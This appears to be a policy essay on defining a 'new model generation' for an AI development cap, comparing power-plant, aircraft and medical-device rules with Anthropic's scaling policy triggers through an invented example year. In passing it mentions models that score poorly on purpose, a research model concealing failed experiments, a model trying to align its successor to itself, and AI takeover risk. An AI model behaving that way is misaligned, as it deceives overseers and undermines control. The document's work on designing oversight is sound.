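In the 1970s Congress required new power plants to meet strict pollution standards but left existing ones largely alone until their owners modified them. The Clean Air Act defines a modification as any physical change, or change in the method of operation, that increases emissions. Under the permit programme for areas with relatively clean air, a "major modification" must also cause a significant net increase, such as 40 tons of sulphur dioxide a year. The owner then needs a permit and must install the best available pollution controls. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) exempts routine maintenance, repair and replacement, and it does not treat longer operating hours alone as a modification.

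Between 1988 and 2000, Duke Energy replaced or redesigned tubing in the boilers of its coal plants without getting these permits. The work extended the plants' lives and let them run for more hours. The US government sued in 2000, and the campaign group Environmental Defense joined the case. The two sides disagreed about what counted as an increase in emissions. If new tubes let a unit that emits one ton of sulphur dioxide an hour run for 7,000 hours a year instead of 6,000, its hourly emissions stay the same, but its annual emissions rise by 1,000 tons, 25 times the threshold.

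The lower courts sided with Duke. They held that the permit programme had to measure the hourly rate because another programme under the same Act did so, using the same statutory definition of "modification". The Supreme Court disagreed in *Environmental Defense v. Duke Energy Corp.* (2007), holding that the EPA could interpret one definition differently in two programmes with different purposes, and that the permit regulations were about annual emissions. The parties settled in 2015, nearly fifteen years after the suit began.

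The same dispute can arise over AI. Suppose a developer halves the cost of running a model without improving its test scores, then runs twice as many copies in its own research. Each copy's ability is like the hourly rate, and the total work of all the copies is like the annual emissions. Neither training compute nor benchmark scores would reflect the increase in total work. That might not matter much under a cap meant for reviewing each model's behaviour, but it would matter under one meant to slow AI's contribution to AI research. Drafters could avoid years of argument by specifying whether the cap concerns the ability of each copy or the total work of all copies.

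The routine-maintenance exemption has caused as much trouble. The EPA has judged projects case by case on their nature, extent, purpose, frequency and cost, so the outcome is hard to predict. In 2003 it tried to set a fixed threshold, under which replacing equipment would be routine if it cost no more than 20 per cent of the value of the whole unit and met some other conditions. An owner could have rebuilt most of a unit through a handful of separate projects, much as a developer could split a large AI update to stay under a one-third threshold. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2006 because the Act covers "any" physical change.

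Under EPA rules from 2002, a power company can also choose its emissions baseline from any 24 consecutive months in the five years before a project. It will naturally choose a period of high emissions, which makes the increase look smaller. An AI developer allowed to choose its baseline model would likewise choose the strongest.

### What a cap can borrow

The table compares how the three regimes handle a change to an existing product.

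| | What makes it new, or brings a new review | What the regulator or company compares it with | Who decides first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | A change so extensive that nearly the whole design needs re-examination | In practice, often a recent version | The FAA, on the company's application |
| Medical devices | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change in intended use | The version the FDA last cleared | The manufacturer |
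| Power plants | A physical or operational change that significantly raises annual emissions | Emissions in a past period that the owner selects | The owner |

Exemptions for repairs are hard to keep narrow, because a repair can also be an improvement. Duke's new tubes fixed worn boilers and also let them run for longer. The aviation committee proposed exempting safety improvements, changes for environmental compliance, special-purpose aircraft, applications made within five years and "other changes found to be acceptable to the FAA". It also proposed letting aircraft already over the threshold grow by up to another 10 per cent. A cap would be safer if it exempted only updates that testers confirm have not raised the model's abilities, whatever the developer's reason for making them.

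Leaving the first decision to the company saves the regulator work, and it works tolerably when an inspector can order a correction later. It would work badly for a cap, because a model could help to build several successors while a court considered whether it was new. The FAA's role is closer to what a cap needs, but the independence of an outside decision depends on who makes it. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) criticised the FAA's reliance on Boeing employees to check compliance on its behalf.

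Unlike a rate limit, all three regimes determine how much scrutiny a product gets, without limiting how many new products may appear. Boeing can apply for as many new type certificates as it can afford. If the FAA wrongly treats an amended aircraft as new, Boeing loses time and money on unnecessary tests. Under a cap of one generation a year, the same mistake would use up an AI developer's whole allowance. Developers would therefore fight harder over borderline cases than aircraft manufacturers do, and a regulator could not simply count every doubtful case as new.

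A rate limit would also have to count every move of the fixed reference point as one of the developer's allowed generations. Aviation authorities want manufacturers to re-examine whole aircraft more often, so moving the reference point forward is a reasonable reward for doing it. If an AI developer could move its reference point just by passing a full evaluation, it could improve a model almost to the threshold for a new generation, pass the evaluation, and repeat this as many times a year as it liked.

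## Putting several definitions into one rule

Each counting event misses changes that another would catch, so a drafter might combine several. Anthropic did this in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published commitments on catastrophic risk. The policy determined when staff had to test a model thoroughly, not how many models the company could build, but Anthropic still had to decide when a changed model was different enough to matter.

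### Anthropic's triggers for a new assessment

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), staff ran preliminary checks on new and existing models. They were looking for any model that was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through a comprehensive assessment. A model met that description if at least one of two conditions held:

- On automated tests in risk-relevant domains, it had at least four times the "Effective Compute" of the earlier model.
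- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out its abilities had accumulated.

The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could also order a full assessment when neither condition held. Otherwise the model needed no further testing.

Effective compute expresses an improvement in test results as a multiple of training compute. Researchers work out how results improve when they train the same kind of model with more compute. If a new model does as well as the old one would have done with K times its compute, then its effective compute is K times higher. Better algorithms raise the figure as well as bigger runs, so roughly

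K = r × e,

where r is the ratio of the two models' actual training compute and e is the gain in algorithmic efficiency. A company that doubles both reaches the fourfold line. Anthropic planned to track the measure during pretraining, on a weighted mix of data from fields such as coding and science. It called the method an open research question and said it might switch to another metric.

Anthropic defined effective compute for pretrained models but had no metric for gains from fine-tuning, better prompts or scaffolds, so it used a six-month trigger for those. A developer can't avoid this trigger by splitting up its improvements, but the trigger applies no matter how much the model has improved. That was tolerable when it led to about a month of testing. Under a succession cap, the same trigger would use up part of a developer's allowance even if the model had barely changed.

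The interval was originally three months. In its account of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. The longer interval may well have led to better tests, but the change also shows that a self-imposed deadline is weak, because the company that sets it can extend it after missing it.

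Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under version 3.4, dated 8 July, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and a new release does not by itself require one. Each report covers all the company's publicly available models, along with internal models that it thinks could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. These internal models include any that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has publicly analysed. It must also do so within 30 days of finding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than those models.

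The timing rules give no figure for "significantly", so the new triggers are less precise than the old fourfold line, but they do cover internal use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, discusses an unreleased system called Model 2 alongside Mythos 5. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Model 2 finished training in July, and Models 3 and 4 followed by October. Counting only releases would have missed all three while they stayed inside the company.

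A definition based on compute alone would not have been enough either. The Indian Express reports METR's estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

### One year, counted eight ways

Suppose a company starts the year with a model that counts as a generation. It took 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP to train and scores 160 on an index like Epoch AI's. All the company's updates that year build on this January model. In June the company also pretrains a separate model from random weights and tests it only internally. Its researchers use the January model for their own work until November, when they switch to the latest update.

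| Month | Training | New compute (10^26 FLOP) | Score | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Baseline model | 3.0 | 160 | Released |
| February | Update | 0.8 | 162 | Released |
| April | Update | 0.9 | 164 | Released |
| June | Fresh pretraining run | 3.5 | 161 | Internal testing |
| July | Update | 0.2 | 167 | Released |
| August to October | 92 daily updates | 0.1 in all | 169 at the end | Released |
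| November | Update | 0.6 | 172 | Internal, for AI research |

The number of new generations after January depends on the rule:

| Rule | New generations | When |
|---|---|---|
| Large pretraining runs | 1 | June |
| One-third compute rule, each update separately | 0 | – |
| One-third compute rule, updates added together | 1 | April |
| Five-point rise over the weights each update started from | 0 | – |
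| Five-point rise over the last counted generation | 2 | July, November |
| Releases, without daily updates | 3 | February, April, July |
| Releases, with daily updates | 95 | February to October |
| First use in AI research | 1 | November |

A third of the January model's compute is 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, and no single update uses that much. The February and April updates together use 1.7 × 10^26, so the cumulative rule counts a new generation in April. The total is then 4.7 × 10^26, and the next generation would need about 1.6 × 10^26 more, but the company adds only 0.9 × 10^26 to this line in the rest of the year.

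The largest step between consecutive versions is three points on the index. The July model scores 167, seven points above the last counted generation, and becomes the new baseline. The November model scores exactly five points above that, so a slightly lower score would have left only one counted generation.

Three of the rules count one generation each, but each counts a different model. The pretraining rule counts the June model, which scores three points below the one already on sale. The compute rule counts the April update. The research-use rule counts the November model, which matters most if the worry is handovers. Of the other rules, only the one that measures capability from the last counted generation also counts the November model. Two definitions can therefore give the same number of generations but lead reviewers to examine different systems.

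### Any trigger, or several at once

Anthropic's 2025 rule took effect when either of its two conditions was met. A cap built the same way might count a new generation whenever a developer did any one of four things: completed a large pretraining run, added a third to a model's compute, raised its score by five points, or began using it in AI research. Suppose each count also reset the compute and capability baselines for that line of models. The invented company would then have four new generations. The first would come in April, from added compute, and the second in June, from pretraining. The third would come at the end of October, when the daily updates reach a score of 169, five points above the April model, and the fourth in November, when the researchers switch models.

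Under a yearly allowance of two, the company would have reached its limit by June, with half the allowance spent on a model that it never sold or used for research. It would have to stop the daily updates at the end of October and keep its researchers on the January model. An any-trigger rule is hard to evade because the developer has to avoid every trigger, but it also lets a harmless event count against the allowance.

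If a generation counted only when all four events happened to the same model, the company would have no new generations. A developer could avoid such a rule indefinitely by never doing a fresh pretraining run. Requiring two of the four events gives a more sensible result here. The July model qualifies on compute and capability, the November model qualifies on capability and research use, and the June run doesn't count. But this rule lets a developer go as far as it likes on one measure, which is also the weakness of the aviation committee's three-out-of-five test.

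A rule could also give each kind of event its own limit, such as one large pretraining run, two five-point rises and one change of research model a year. The company would have complied with all three limits, and its June experiment would not have used up its allowance for a capability improvement. However, the regulator would have to choose and defend three numbers, and inspectors would have to check three kinds of evidence.

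### Baselines for parallel models and related companies

A combined rule needs a baseline for each measure, and small changes in wording can change that baseline. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (April 2026) required a discussion whenever a newly released model was significantly more capable than any in the most recent Risk Report. By version 3.4, the policy compared the new model with every model whose risks the company had analysed in any public document, including the system cards published with new models.

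For the invented company, suppose the last Risk Report covered the January model and each release since has come with a system card. The July model is seven points above the January model but only three above the April model. The April wording would require the company to explain the seven-point rise, while the July wording would require it to explain only the three-point rise, which it could more easily call insignificant. The July wording makes sense for a disclosure policy because it avoids repeating the same analysis, but in a cap it would let each release raise the baseline for the next.

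The June run gives the company two lines of models, and the regulator has to decide whether they share a baseline. Suppose the company post-trains the June model from 161 to 171 over the next year. It never counts as a new generation if the baseline is the company's best model, at 172, but it counts twice if the baseline is its own starting score. The company-wide baseline fits a cap on capability, since the company could already do everything the index measures at that level. The separate baseline fits a cap meant to allow time for review, because outsiders have never examined the June model and what they learned about the January line may not apply to it.

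In either case, the allowance should cover the whole company. Otherwise, a company could get another allowance by opening another line. Compute also has to be added up across lines whenever one model teaches another, to prevent the splitting by distillation described earlier.

Similar problems arise between companies. If every legal entity had its own allowance, a developer could set up a subsidiary, give it a copy of the weights and let it train the next generation. The simplest answer is to treat companies under common control as one developer and to count a contractor's work for a developer toward that developer's allowance. Acquisitions need a rule too, since a developer that had used its allowance could otherwise buy a firm that hadn't.

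The rule is harder to apply to independent companies that exchange weights. One developer could license a counted model to another, which raises the model's score by five points and licenses it back. If the model keeps its baseline when the weights are transferred, the second company has made a new generation, and the first should also have to count it when it starts using the improved model.

### The burden of proof

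Scores and compute estimates are uncertain, so a rule has to specify who bears the burden of proof when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic's 2025 policy put the burden on the company. If staff could not show that a model was far enough below a dangerous capability threshold, the company would act as though the model had crossed it. However, the company also judged whether it had met that burden, because its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision.

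Who bears the burden of proof can make a large difference. Suppose each score on the index has a typical error of 1.3 points, about the same as the error in Epoch AI's score for GPT-5.2 Pro. The difference between two independent scores then has a typical error of about 1.8 points. If the developer must be 90 per cent sure that the rise is below five points, the measured rise has to be less than about 2.6. If the regulator must be 90 per cent sure that the rise is at least five points, the measured rise has to be at least about 7.4.

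If the developer bears the burden of proof, the invented company has three new generations, in April, July and November. If the regulator bears it, the company has only one, in mid-August, when the daily updates take the score to about 167.4. The November model is then less than five points above the new baseline. Under the best estimate, the company has two. The clause that assigns the burden could affect the count more than months of negotiation over the size of the threshold.

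A dispute over Anthropic's models in 2026 shows how long such uncertainty can last. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus for its share offering that it had met the threshold. If METR's doubt had been enough to shift the burden, the threshold would have applied almost four months earlier.

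The November statement would not have helped anyone count generations. As Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic based its finding on what it expected of future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had said with uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. Both assessments can be right, but a cap requires a particular model and a date. Anthropic's policy also uses the word "generation" without defining it. A footnote to the threshold in version 3.4 reads "Over at least three model generations".

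Outsiders can't easily check such findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This may be reasonable in a public report, but a regulator enforcing a cap would need the unredacted evidence. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes one safeguard in the company's policy, a review by an independent third party when a model is "highly capable" and the report is "significantly redacted". GovAI calls the capability condition a very high bar, and Anthropic decides whether a model meets it.

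A regulator could ease the burden by counting a doubtful model provisionally. The developer would immediately lose one generation from its allowance, and get it back if independent tests showed that the change was too small. This would stop a company from using a new model to build successors during a long dispute. It would still delay a company whose model turned out not to count, so the regulator would need to set a deadline for the tests. Anthropic aimed to finish its own comprehensive assessments in about a month.

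### Whether safety fixes should count

A cap that counts every change can make a developer hesitate to repair a dangerous model. Suppose the invented company's July update began as a repair. Testers found that the April model would help users break into computer networks, so engineers retrained it to refuse. They included other improvements in the same update, and the score rose by three points. If the cap allowed one generation a year, releasing the repaired model would use up that year's allowance. The company might leave the flaw in place until it had a bigger improvement to release with the fix.

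If the regulator exempted the repair completely, it would have to leave those three points out of the total. The company would then reach the five-point line in mid-September instead of July, at a score of 168. The November model would be only four points above that and would not count, so calling one update a repair would cut the year's count from two to one. Developers would soon find a safety reason for most updates. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities, and thinks a regulator would find it very difficult to separate the two.

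A narrower exemption removes most of the incentive to relabel. The developer could release a repair immediately, even with no allowance left, but any rise in capability would still count toward the running total. In the example, the July update would not start a new generation, but the first daily update in August would, so the company would gain a few weeks at most. If it had already used up its allowance, the regulator could count the generation against the following year's allowance and limit how often a company could do this.

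To check that a repair hasn't raised a model's abilities, testers need a version without the new refusals. A model that refuses questions about hacking will score badly on them even if it is able to answer them, so a company could hide a real gain behind a safety fix. Anthropic's 2025 policy dealt with a related problem by requiring comprehensive tests on models without safety mechanisms that could obscure their abilities. A cap could require the same, though the unprotected copy would need tight security.

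Many urgent repairs don't need new weights. The 2025 policy listed interim measures for a model that needed stronger safeguards, such as blocking some answers, switching to a less capable model in one domain or making automated monitoring more sensitive. As a last resort, the company would withdraw the model and replace it with one below the threshold. None of these would count as a new generation under a rule based on weights, and returning to an earlier version shouldn't count either. The interim measures are less useful when the fault lies in a model's dispositions. A filter on dangerous answers does little about a research model that conceals failed experiments, so a developer would have to return to an older model or retrain the faulty one.

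### Slowing development without counting generations

Critics of a cap could take the invented year as evidence that regulators shouldn't count generations at all. Eight defensible rules give counts from 0 to 95, and better measurement would not reconcile them, because they count different things. If the purpose of the cap is to reduce risk or slow the rise in capability, a regulator could try to do that directly.

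The AI Futures Project proposes several rules, including a minimum age for research models, which avoids most of the counting problem. A variant sets a ceiling on the Epoch Capabilities Index for any model that conducts or assists AI research. With a ceiling of 170, the invented company could have used every model except November's in its research, and nobody would have had to decide which models were new generations. The regulator would still have to deal with changes in the index and with models that score poorly on purpose. The group also says that a constant ceiling would be feasible for the US alone only if it were fairly high.

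#### Minimum shares of compute

Another of the group's proposals would require companies to use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research whose results they publish. That would leave 5 per cent for developing more capable models, including training, experiments and running AI researchers. The invented company used 6.1 × 10^26 FLOP for training after January. If its chips performed 10^28 FLOP over that period, training alone would have taken 6.1 per cent, exceeding the limit. Auditors could establish this without deciding whether the June run or the July update was a new model.

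The AI Futures Project assumes that the published safety work would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5 per cent of compute on them would. A company that previously spent half its compute on capabilities would therefore face a fivefold cut. But the limit is a share of the company's total compute, which keeps growing. If the company doubled its compute every year, it would return to its old level of capability research in about two years and four months. Algorithmic progress would continue in the meantime.

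The group acknowledges other weaknesses. Companies could generate training data before the rule took effect and use it later. Engineers could keep making models cheaper to run, even under a complete ban on capability research. Most of the extra time would also come while AIs were still fairly weak, but the group thinks a slowdown is most valuable later, when more capable AIs can help with safety research.

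If companies have to publish everything from the safety share, they may keep their best algorithms out of safety experiments, which would make the results less relevant to frontier models. The group suggests starting with a 5 per cent share and letting companies withhold some code, such as code revealing a model's architecture. The government could raise the share once the arrangement was producing safety research without much capability progress. Regulators would also use capability tests to adjust the shares, so the method still relies on the index, but an error in the index would no longer determine whether a company could release a model.

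#### A monthly limit on risk

The group's preferred rule would limit risk directly. Several outside assessors, with the same access as an employee, would estimate the chance that a company's operations over a coming period would lead to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would average their estimates, using the same weights for every company, and might require the result to stay below 1 per cent a month.

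The 1 per cent figure comes from an illustrative scenario in which full automation of coding leads to AI that outperforms top experts at almost every mental task within 18 months. At full speed, the group puts the chance of takeover at 75 per cent, and it thinks regulation might reduce that to about 40 per cent while keeping the US ahead of China. With three companies, each at 1 per cent a month for 18 months, the combined risk is

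1 − 0.99^54 ≈ 42 per cent,

which is close to the target. The group calls this an enormously high limit. For comparison, the FAA allows a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

The total risk depends heavily on how long the dangerous period lasts. If slowing down added another year, the three companies would face 90 company-months of risk instead of 54, and at 1 per cent a month the total risk would be about 60 per cent. A monthly limit therefore doesn't guarantee a lower total risk. The regulator would have to lower the monthly limit as the period lengthened or set a limit for the whole period.

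Unlike a succession cap, a risk limit would reward a company for reducing its estimated risk, for example by using a safer but less efficient algorithm or withdrawing a model caught trying to align its successor to itself. But the estimates would depend on judgement. The AI Futures Project notes that METR's existing assessment of frontier risk contains no quantitative estimates. METR and Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain how to interpret much of the evidence on research acceleration. If experts disagree about what is happening inside a company now, they will struggle to tell a monthly risk of 0.5 per cent from one of 2 per cent.

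The group also worries that companies would press assessors for lower estimates, and that a hostile government could use the process to punish a company it disliked. It thinks compute shares are harder to abuse, because they apply equally to every company and an auditor can show fairly clearly whether a company has complied. A count of generations would be harder to abuse than the estimates but easier to abuse than compute shares, because an inspector can check training records and fingerprints, but borderline updates leave room for favouritism.

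Neither compute shares nor a risk limit guarantees any time between one model and the next. A company that used only 5 per cent of its compute for capabilities could still start using a new model to develop its successor on the day training ended. Risk assessors could object, but only if they knew about the model. Their forecasts for the coming month would depend on which models the company planned to use, so they would still need a definition of a new model. That definition could be very broad, because an unnecessary report would only take the assessors some time to read, whereas counting a model unnecessarily under a cap could use up a developer's allowance for the year.
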